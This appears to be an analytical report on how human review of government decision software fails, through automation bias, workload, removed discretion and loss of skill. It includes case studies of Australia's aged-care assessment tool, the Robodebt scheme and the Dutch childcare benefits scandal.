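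The meta-analysis also predates the Colorado and admissions results, which come from professionals making real decisions, but these results don't overturn it. Grimon and Mills consider their result consistent with Vaccaro's because their social workers had the advantage of knowing what the caller had just reported, which the algorithm didn't know. The better judges in Angelova's study also seem to have made good use of facts outside the score. We have much less reason to expect officials to correct the software if they see only what it has already processed. The housing caseworker, for example, would have needed the date the claimant's job ended.

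This matters more as the software improves. If a newer model outperforms caseworkers on every kind of file, the pattern Vaccaro found implies that caseworkers' overrides will increasingly replace right answers with wrong ones. The model's remaining errors will also be rarer and presumably harder to spot. An agency that measured a good catch rate in 2022 can't assume the rate still holds after replacing its software.

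The form of the output probably matters too. Colorado's teams and the admissions officers saw a number and had to decide what to do, while Kentucky's judges and Spain's police received a proposed answer. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. No study here varies only the form of the output, so its separate effect is uncertain. Workload, fear of blame and the tendency to trust a machine presumably account for some of the remaining differences.

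Some of the disagreement comes from limits on what researchers can observe. If a judge jails a defendant whom the score rated safe, nobody will learn whether that person would have committed a crime, so the override can't be counted as a correction or a mistake. Similarly, police protection may prevent the attack that would have shown it was needed. Courts and police forces therefore have a valid excuse for not knowing their catch rate.

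A benefits agency has much less difficulty establishing whether a decision was correct, because facts such as whether a claimant's earnings had stopped on a given date can still be checked after the refusal letter has gone out. A second official who hasn't seen the software's recommendations can take a random sample of old claims, call the employers and work out what each decision should have been. By comparing those answers with the log of recommendations and final decisions, the agency could estimate how many of the software's mistakes its caseworkers catch.

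## Diagnosing how human judgment is displaced

A low catch rate shows that review is failing but not why. The housing caseworker might have confirmed the wrong refusal because she trusted the software, because she had only three minutes, because disagreeing meant writing a justification, or because the rules left her no choice. These causes need different remedies. Training, for example, does not help an official who has no power to disagree. An inspector therefore has to work out which causes are present, and in many offices there will be more than one.

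### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias often begins with the order in which information appears on the screen. A caseworker who sees the system's recommendation to refuse before she reads the file will read it to check whether refusal is reasonable, which is easier than working out the right decision. Any evidence for refusal then seems conclusive, while evidence against it seems like a minor detail still to be resolved.

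Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. Suppose a social worker would rate a family's risk at 15 out of 20 without seeing the software's score. The software shows 6, she thinks that is too low, and she enters 9. The log records an override, even though seeing the score lowered her rating by six points.

Both effects can occur while a person keeps full formal authority, according to research summarised in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026). The wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police acted on a false facial recognition match, may be an example, but nobody recorded how the detectives weighed the match, so carelessness or pressure to close the case could also explain it. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. Participants reported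 that public servants tend to trust AI output without thinking much about it, but they were a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts.

Agreement with the software's recommendation doesn't by itself show that it displaced an official's judgment. To test for this, an inspector should select files that contained evidence against the recommendation, such as an employer's letter giving the date a job ended, and give them to officials who can't see the recommendation. If these officials catch the mistake much more often than colleagues who saw the recommendation, it probably misled those colleagues. If they miss it too, the problem is something else, perhaps a lack of training or time.

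### Minutes per file

An agency with a backlog buys software that prepares cases faster, and managers then raise the number of cases each official should close. Eventually the official has just enough time to read the software's recommendation. She stops checking it without being told to, because one phone call to an employer would put her behind for the day.

Suppose the housing caseworker has 450 minutes a day for 150 files, and needs two minutes to confirm a recommendation or 20 to check one properly. She can check eight files and must confirm the other 142 more or less unread, though she is formally the reviewer for all of them. The eight checks could still be valuable if she has a good idea of where the software goes wrong.

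The UK Home Office may be a real case of this mechanism. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained about an immigration algorithm, refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but doesn't give the minutes spent per case. A backlog alone doesn't establish the mechanism. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, yet an assessment can take up to three hours when a person has complex needs. Those assessors face a different obstacle, which is that they can't change the result.

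An inspector can estimate how long a competent check takes, multiply that by the number of cases the office closed, and compare the total with the hours staff worked. If proper checks would have taken three times the available hours, most of them didn't happen. This method works even where the agency keeps no log of overrides.

### When disagreeing takes more work

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) algorithm recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International spent a year making information requests, and complained to the data protection regulator, before the Home Office disclosed how the tool works. The department still won't list the decisions the tool covers. Training materials mention applications from EU citizens to stay in the UK, the conditions of immigration bail, and deportations.

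Officials must explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not why they accept one. A rejection can also be changed for longer than an acceptance can. Privacy International argues that these features push officials towards accepting. The argument is stronger for the first feature. If an explanation takes five minutes and an official handles 40 recommendations a day, rejecting a quarter of them would take 50 minutes that accepting them all would not. The effect of the second feature is less clear, because the extra time might let managers press for a reversal or just let the official reconsider.

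In a statement supporting a later complaint by Privacy International to the regulator, lawyers for people in immigration detention said that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons, as the rule would lead one to expect. This is evidence only about records, since an official who thought hard about a case and agreed would also leave the reasons blank. The disclosed documents show how the tool is designed, but not how often officials reject its recommendations or whether they would do so more often if accepting and rejecting took equal effort.

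Written reasons for departing from the software's recommendation can be useful, as with the Dutch welfare tool Avola, but requiring them only for departures can discourage officials from overriding it. An inspector can check for this imbalance by sitting at the official's screen, processing one case each way, and counting the fields, approvals and minutes each requires. A drop in overrides just after an agency introduces a justification form also suggests that the form is deterring them, provided the software did not improve at the same time.

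Managers can also discourage disagreement without adding a form, by monitoring only the people who disagree. When Australia restricted overrides of its aged-care tool in late 2025, the health department planned to check regularly who was still using the override function and to raise it with the assessment organisations when managing their contracts. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", but these organisations depend on it for their income, and few would want a reputation for overriding.

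### Cases that nobody opens

All of this assumes that a case reaches a person. Often software sorts the cases first, sends some to officials, and settles or postpones the rest. Reviewers have no influence over the cases they never see, however careful, well trained and free to disagree they are.

When caseworkers review only some claims, their review can also look more effective than it is. Suppose software handles 10,000 claims and gets 400 wrong. It refers 1,000 claims to caseworkers, including 100 of the wrong ones, and they correct 80. The agency can truthfully report that caseworkers catch 80 percent of the errors they see, but they catch only 20 percent of all errors because the other 300 wrong claims were never referred to them.

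IPIC does some of this sorting, as its name implies. An official deciding whether to act against one person doesn't learn from that case whom the software passed over, or why. In Australian aged care, a separate algorithm sets each person's priority category. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that police software for sorting incoming reports may seem like routine clerical help until it repeatedly ranks one type of crime at the bottom and that crime's victims come mostly from one group. This could happen without any officer making a bad decision.

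To detect selection, an inspector should ask how many cases were closed or left waiting without anyone opening them, and whether anyone regularly examines a random sample of those cases. An agency whose accuracy figures come only from files that staff reviewed does not know how the other cases turned out.

### Removing discretion by rule

Australia is the clearest example of a government that kept a human decision-maker but removed their power to decide. Since November 2025, its Support at Home programme has paid for care that lets older people stay at home. A trained assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding. A second official, the assessment delegate, then formally approves the level, but neither the assessor nor the delegate may change it, even if they are sure it is wrong.

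The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, include talking points that officials prepared for assessment organisations just before the change. According to these, assessors "must" accept the tool's outcome for ongoing home support and can override it only for certain other services, such as end-of-life care and residential homes. Officials also prepared an answer explaining that assessors could not override the outcome for First Nations people, although they could choose culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

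At a Senate hearing in 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. The official Julia Atkinson replied that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. Assessors can type notes about a person's circumstances, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, so a fact that fits none of the tool's questions can influence the advice a person receives but not their funding.

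This is much stronger evidence than a blank in a register, because the department itself states that the people in the loop can't reach a different result. Some earlier documents would have misled an outsider. HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged-care news site, reported that a May 2025 guide explicitly allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results. Yet officials told the Senate that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guide, to remove the override.

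The government has a serious argument for the change. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the hearing that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put 20 to 25 percent of approved packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the figure reached 60 percent. Differences in health might explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it. Discretion can be unfair, and anyone who wants to restore it should say how they would prevent such disparities.

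But a fixed rule, applied consistently, can fail everyone with the same unusual combination of needs. To reassure people on this point, the department said it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed those data for the department, had mainly considered whether they were fit for a system that would run alongside funding assessments without setting the funding directly. It listed the possibility that a human would still make the final decision as a limitation of its opinion, and it did not examine whether the algorithm was good enough to replace that person. Assessors in the small 2022 trial of the tool could also override it. The department therefore introduced the tool without the override that had been available in testing, although it later revised the algorithm using data from more than 200,000 further assessments.

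Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. By the time of the hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review and finished 181. Of those, 24, or about 13 percent, led to a different decision. This percentage is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review within the 28-day limit are more likely than others to have a good case, and many frail people won't ask.

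The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. It recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A month later, a Senate committee also called for an override (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The Senate had already passed an opposition bill on human oversight against the government's wishes, and the minister, Sam Rae, had promised his own mechanism (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The government expects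 a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

In the meantime, the department has let assessors reopen and amend an assessment after the tool produces its result. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that sector experts see this as avoiding the issue. Editing may correct honest mistakes, but an assessor who can change the answers and not the result also has a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right. An inspector could look for amendments made soon after an assessor saw a low funding level.

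The basic test for this mechanism is to ask the official to name two different outcomes she could lawfully give the person in front of her. If she can name only one, her workload and training don't matter.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Australia's disability insurance scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment of support needs, which many people fear will become "robo-planning". The scheme may come to resemble the aged-care system, depending on who can change the budget the tool produces.

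### Discretion moves to the designers

When officials lose discretion, somebody else has usually gained it. A person still has to decide how much a fall or an absent carer should count, but now decides it once, for everybody. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but software guides and limits what they can do. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the cases, and the remaining staff mostly build and manage the system or answer questions from the public. Discretion passes to the people who turn the law into software, and the checks that a constitutional state places on individual officials are hard to apply to them.

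The aged-care algorithm considers three layers in turn: what the person can do, how well their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. An official said in an October 2025 internal email that the legal rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations, the statistical formulas that make up the third. So part of what determines an older person's funding was missing from the published law. The official also said that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. The Ombudsman later said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". Both can be right, since the formulas were simple enough to understand if the department disclosed them. The department published information about the classification algorithm in October 2026, but the Ombudsman was unsure whether experts could use it to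 reproduce the results.

The Australian case also complicates the Dutch account, because the tool's designers did not get the version they wanted either. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, regards the version in use as a betrayal of what the group intended. When senators asked who had removed the override, Pugh said that the decision was "made by government". Discretion had moved past the technical staff to ministers and budget officials. In principle this makes it easier to hold someone politically responsible, but Pugh's answer did not identify who in government made the decision.

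Designers can also take away discretion that parliament has granted by leaving the software as it is. In 2022, a change in Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF*, the department that developed the change never built it into the computer system. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the system went on freezing payments incorrectly for more than two years. It automatically cancelled the payments of 45 people before the department paused such decisions in September 2024. Someone reading only the statute would have concluded that a person was using judgment in these cases.

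An inspector can mark each place in the law where an official "may" do something, then look for the screen where an official makes that choice. If there is no such screen, the choice has disappeared or somebody made it in advance. The inspector can then pick one important threshold or weight and ask for the document in which a named person approved it.

### Loss of skill

When software handles the ordinary cases, officials lose the practice that teaches them to judge difficult ones. Experienced staff can compare a recommendation with what they would have decided themselves, but as they retire, they are replaced by people who have only seen cases with a recommendation attached. Eventually the agency's reviewers still have the authority and time to disagree but don't know when they should, and the agency can't switch the software off because nobody could do the work without it.

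This is plausible, but there is little evidence from government offices. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI was "eating into critical thinking skills", but was repeating what they had heard of other research. Australian aged care may provide a test. Its assessors still examine people but no longer choose the level of funding, and if the new review route opens in 2027, somebody will need to be good at making that choice.

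An agency could measure the loss of human judgment by giving staff a set of old files without the software's recommendations every year and checking whether their decisions get worse. An easier method is to ask what happened the last time the system was down. If the office stopped making decisions, its staff may already depend on the software for judgment as well as speed.

### When the software does the analysis

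The software in these examples mostly produces a score, a category or a recommendation. Language models can also write the case summary, the risk assessment and the reasons for the decision, which used to be the reviewer's work. Relins and Birks argue that human review made sense for older, narrow tools because the tool and the reviewer did different jobs. A tool estimated someone's chance of reoffending with a known error rate. An officer didn't have to check the calculation and could decide how to interpret the estimate using knowledge of the person that the tool lacked.

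A written analysis leaves less for the person to add and is harder to question. An officer can usually learn something about a colleague's conclusion from the quality of the reasoning, but a language model can write well-organised prose whether or not it is right. Its fluency is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, which makes the officer's job harder. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those models were adjusted or instructed to persuade, so the result shouldn't be applied directly to a tool that summarises witness statements.

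The use of a text can also change after someone has decided how carefully to check it. An incident summary may seem like a minor convenience to the officer who generates it, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child is in danger. Councils also can't assign reviewers to AI tools they don't know their staff are using. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues spoke of more than a thousand users a month reaching ChatGPT through a council's network, and others described staff using such tools secretly.

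Officials may even hand the review to a model. In Tasmania, the state treasury questioned a hotel developer's claims about the jobs its project would create. Other officials said they had found the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, according to *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, an opinion piece in The Point. People were involved at every stage, but it isn't clear that any of them did the analysis. In such a case, the inspector should ask what the reviewer looked at besides the model's answer.

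### Can an agency have both speed and review?

From this, Relins and Birks draw the stronger conclusion in their July 2026 paper that an agency can't have both the full productivity gains of general-purpose AI and real human review. They argue that to find a mistake in an analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the software, or work it out, which means redoing the work the software was supposed to save. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of such models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks.

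The claim is literally true, because any check takes some time, but the size of the remaining gain matters more. Let *p* be the minutes an official needs to do a task alone, *v* the minutes needed to check the model's version, and *e* the share of outputs so wrong that she has to start again. If the check finds every such error, each task takes *v* + *ep* minutes on average, and the agency saves *p* − *v* − *ep* minutes.

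Suppose a task takes an hour and one output in ten is unusable. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average task takes 16 minutes and the agency saves 44, nearly three quarters of what it would save with no review at all. If checking takes 50 minutes, it saves only 4. Relins and Birks describe the second situation. Their argument holds where *v* is close to *p*, but they don't show that this is true of every task governments give to language models.

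Checking an answer often takes much less time than producing it. Finding the one relevant letter in an 800-page file may take an afternoon, while confirming that it is the right letter takes a minute. If a model writes that a claimant's job ended on 3 March and cites the payslip, the caseworker can check the date against the payslip. In work like this, an agency can keep most of the time the model saves and still have a person verify the result.

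A model's omissions are much harder to check for. A reviewer can trace each sentence of a summary to its source and still not notice that the summary omits the claimant's dismissal, because noticing it would require reading the whole file. In many public services, reading the file is most of the work. The policing argument is therefore strongest for summaries and assessments of long records that the reviewer doesn't know.

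An easy check may also test the wrong thing. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 test in which models wrote code that passed automatic checks but was often unfit for use. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it checked every date and amount in a draft decision but not whether the draft applied the right rule.

Human review caught an error at a British council when a social worker read Copilot's summary of an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that if the social worker had not read it, the person might not have received the right care plan. To recognise the mistake, she must have known what the assessment contained. Somebody who has just interviewed a family can check a summary for omissions and false statements in minutes because she has already done the slow work of learning about the case. A manager who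 had never met the family would find the same summary far harder to check.

The story is second-hand, and people heard about it because somebody caught the error. When nobody notices a wrong summary, it becomes part of the file. Lyu and colleagues found that councils give little consideration to errors and near misses when they measure the effects of AI, so it isn't known how many social workers in the same position would have confirmed the summary. An inspector could find out by comparing a sample of approved summaries with the original records. The inspector could also ask whether the agency reduced staff or raised targets on the assumption that the drafts would need no checking. If the agency counted the whole hour as saved in its business case, it left no time for review.

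### Agents

AI agents displace human judgment further, because they take actions as well as write text. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) explains in *Governing with agentic AI* that a person sets only the goal and the boundaries. The group's members come from governments already dealing with such systems, and they believe capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements to govern them.

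An agent handling the housing claim might query the tax records, find earnings above the limit, decide it needs no more evidence, and draft the refusal. The caseworker would receive a complete letter with accurate figures. The mistake would be that the agent did not ask whether the job had ended. In effect, the agent would have selected the evidence as well as analysed it, and the person who set the agent's boundaries months earlier would have had more influence over the claim than the caseworker.

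A reviewer can do little about this if she sees only the finished letter. She needs a record of which sources the agent consulted and which available ones it ignored, and she needs to see it before the agent does anything hard to undo. An inspector can take one completed case, list the agent's actions in order, and mark the first point at which a person could have stopped it. If the agent had suspended a payment by then, the claimant may have missed her rent before anybody reviewed her case.

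## Tracing two failures: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two welfare scandals often come up in arguments about human oversight of government software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In the Netherlands, the tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. That both governments needed a human in the loop may be too simple a conclusion, but in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun calls this "basically the key message" of the Australian inquiry.

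Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning. A Deloitte partner who studied it for the inquiry found a "relatively basic" automated system that could not learn from its mistakes, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The Dutch used a learning model to select files, but people made many of the harmful decisions. So neither case shows that adding a human reviewer would have been enough.

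### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing in one fortnight gets help then. Robodebt took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her employer reports the A$26,000 as income for the full year. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

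| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Her real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her income according to averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |

She reported her income correctly and received the right amount. But averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 of income and was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. That produces a debt of A$5,850, which the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises to A$6,435.

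Averaging would have been harmless for someone with a steady job all year, but it produced errors for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned about the error in 2017, though he had thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

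### The checks that disappeared

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces an overview of the old process by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more precise pay records. A mismatch was a reason to investigate, and the officer decided whether there was a debt.

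Robodebt accepted the tax figure unless the recipient disproved it. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the old process would have taken more than 43 years. The promised savings therefore depended on removing most of the human work.

In effect, the scheme gave the officer's job to the recipient. People had to go online and explain discrepancies from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told officers to send callers back to the website. Some recipients confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then spread it over the wrong fortnights.

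Many people never answered. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would be the usual outcome. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

Income averaging was older than Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that officers had long used it "as a last resort" when a thorough search failed to turn up enough information. Robodebt applied averaging without the thorough search. Some of the officials who designed it honestly believed that this made no difference in principle, which helps explain how they could tell colleagues that nothing about the assessment of income had changed.

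### From the debt notice to the cabinet

There may be no official who decided that the woman in the example owed A$6,435, but the people who designed and approved the scheme can be named.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and came up with the idea, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the law. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Ministers were therefore told in a memo of 12 February 2015 that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and the legislative changes together.

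A week later, according to the anti-corruption commission, the Human Services manager Mark Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. This was false. By 3 March the draft cabinet paper did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. The cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 in the social services budget.

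The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission said he should have asked why he was first told the law must change and then given a paper with the opposite advice. In its view, because he didn't ask, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" and failed in his responsibility as a minister. The anti-corruption commission accepted his evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency between the documents. It also said that if he had asked, his department would probably have assured him that it now understood the proposal better, and nobody could have blamed him for believing that.

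Part of the disagreement comes from the questions they asked. The anti-corruption commission was looking for dishonesty, and it accepted that a minister answers for a department's failings whether or not he is personally at fault. But it rejected the claim that Morrison should have realised the paper was misleading. It noted that committee members met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and worked from summaries while usually paying little attention to the attached proposals. They relied on departments' assurances much as a caseworker with three minutes per file relies on a recommendation.

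### Warnings, 2014 to 2019

A defender of the scheme might say that its designers made a mistake nobody had noticed. The record rules that out:

| When | Who objected | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services | Left averaging out of the cabinet paper |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services | Defended the scheme and attacked critics in the media |
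| From 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal | Corrected individual cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors, in draft advice | Never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers defending a court case | Recalculated that debt to zero and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | Stopped raising debts on averaging alone that November |

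Staff objected too. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, raised the lack of testing as early as 2014. Others told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced.

The tribunal cases show the limits of human review most clearly. Tribunal members were independent, legally competent and free to reach a different result. Several set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them, but they could only rule on one debt at a time. The department obtained other evidence for the person who had appealed and ignored the tribunal's reasoning for everybody else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions.

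The Commonwealth Ombudsman did have the power to investigate the whole scheme, and began doing so in early 2017. Social Services produced new legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but the advice cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d]" the legal requirements, and ministers cited it against critics for the next two years. In Bovens's terms, an independent forum asked the right question, but the actor misled it and then used its verdict as a defence.

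Secrecy also kept parliament from seeing information that ministers already had. The consultancy PwC reviewed the scheme in 2017 but never delivered its final report. The anti-corruption commission concluded that a senior Human Services official had probably told PwC not to, for fear that the report would leak or become public through an information request. The minister had seen much the same criticism in a slide presentation. The presentation worried officials less because cabinet confidentiality was likely to protect it.

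### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch case began with software that flagged people as suspect, whereas Robodebt's rule calculated a debt. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk-classification model that scored applications by comparing them with earlier ones that officials had judged correct or incorrect. An official then manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

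That official was a human in the loop, though a poorly informed one. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no information about why the model had given a file a high score. They knew that the file was suspect, but could not tell whether the reason was a missing receipt, an unusual number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality. The file therefore gave them no basis for objecting to the use of nationality.

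Careful checking could also make the score look better than it was. Suppose 20 percent of applications contain a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, and the model mostly selects non-Dutch parents for review. Officials will find real mistakes in a fifth of these files, and almost none among Dutch parents because they check so few of them. Each finding is accurate, but the burden falls on one group. If the office then trains the model on those results as examples of incorrect applications, the model learns to select even more people from that group.

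The score does not explain everything that followed. The tax authority also investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to parents who used them before establishing what those parents had done. Here officials chose the targets themselves. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters, and describes the anti-fraud policy as based on the algorithm. BTW Media, writing about the later parliamentary inquiry, warns against looking for a single technical cause. I think that is right, because a risk score alone could not take money from anyone.

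### All or nothing

The consequences of a check depended on the law and on the people applying it. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the benefits office reclaimed the whole year's benefit instead of just the part in doubt.

A family with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,000 from the state and pay €2,000 itself, but be able to document payments of only €11,500. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit in line with the proven costs and reclaim about €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the family would owe the full €10,000 because it could not document €500.

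The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld that approach until October 2019, when it allowed proportionate recovery even though parliament had not changed the statute. The harshness therefore came partly from how officials and judges had read the law, so the claim that officials had no choice is only partly true.

Officials also caused harm that the law did not require. NL Times (2020) reported that they took away benefits without giving reasons and treated people who had filled in a form incorrectly as fraudsters. Parents labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care.

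As in Australia, an insider had objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised that the office had wronged parents in one of the childminding investigations and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

### What the Dutch inquiries found

The Dutch parliament investigated twice. In December 2020, a committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. This established what had happened, but how it could happen remained open, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

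A second committee answered that question in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), a 2024 report of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. In its first conclusion, the committee blamed wrong choices in how legislation was designed, introduced, carried out and amended. It held all three branches of the state responsible. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the committee found that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud.

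The roles of parliament and the courts complicate the chain of accountability from official to minister to parliament. The parliament that judged the ministers had also passed the laws and called for toughness, and the courts that might have protected parents had upheld the recoveries. National Ombudsman Reinier van Zutphen said at the hearings that the government applied the word "fraud" to anyone who made a misstep (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). An official who shared that attitude would have been a weak safeguard, even with ample time and information.

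### Would a reviewer have been enough?

Robodebt came close to testing this. Before the online system opened in 2016, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure if a recipient did not respond. Under that version, a person would have sent the woman in the example the same false debt. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped her, because the error came from the averaging rule, which the officer had to apply.

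The old kind of review probably would have helped, because an officer who called her employer would have learned when the job ended. So Sun's reading of the Australian inquiry is partly right. But that officer would have needed time, the power to demand pay records and permission to drop the debt, and the scheme existed to avoid providing these.

The Royal Commission's proposals on automation go beyond having a person review each decision. It recommended a consistent legal framework, a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to audit automated decisions. Its other recommendations included more face-to-face help and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would have let someone like Whiteford find the flaw before it affected any recipients.

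In the Netherlands, people already reviewed the files the model flagged. Telling them why it had flagged a file might have exposed its use of nationality, and some might have protested. But these explanations would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, the refusal of repayment plans or the investigations that people started without the model.

### Who paid, and how much

The political consequences differed more than the failures did:

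| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | None resigned over the scheme, and the governing coalition lost the 2022 election | A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019 and the whole cabinet in January 2021 |
| Officials | Corruption findings against two in 2026, with no prosecution | Prosecutors declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation |
| Money for victims | Refunds and cancelled debts, then two class action settlements | At least €30,000 for each recognised family |

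The Dutch ministers lost less by resigning than it seems, although their resignation looks like the stronger form of political responsibility. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) calls it a gesture intended to show responsibility. An election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, won, and formed another government. When a whole cabinet resigns, voters also learn little about which minister did what.

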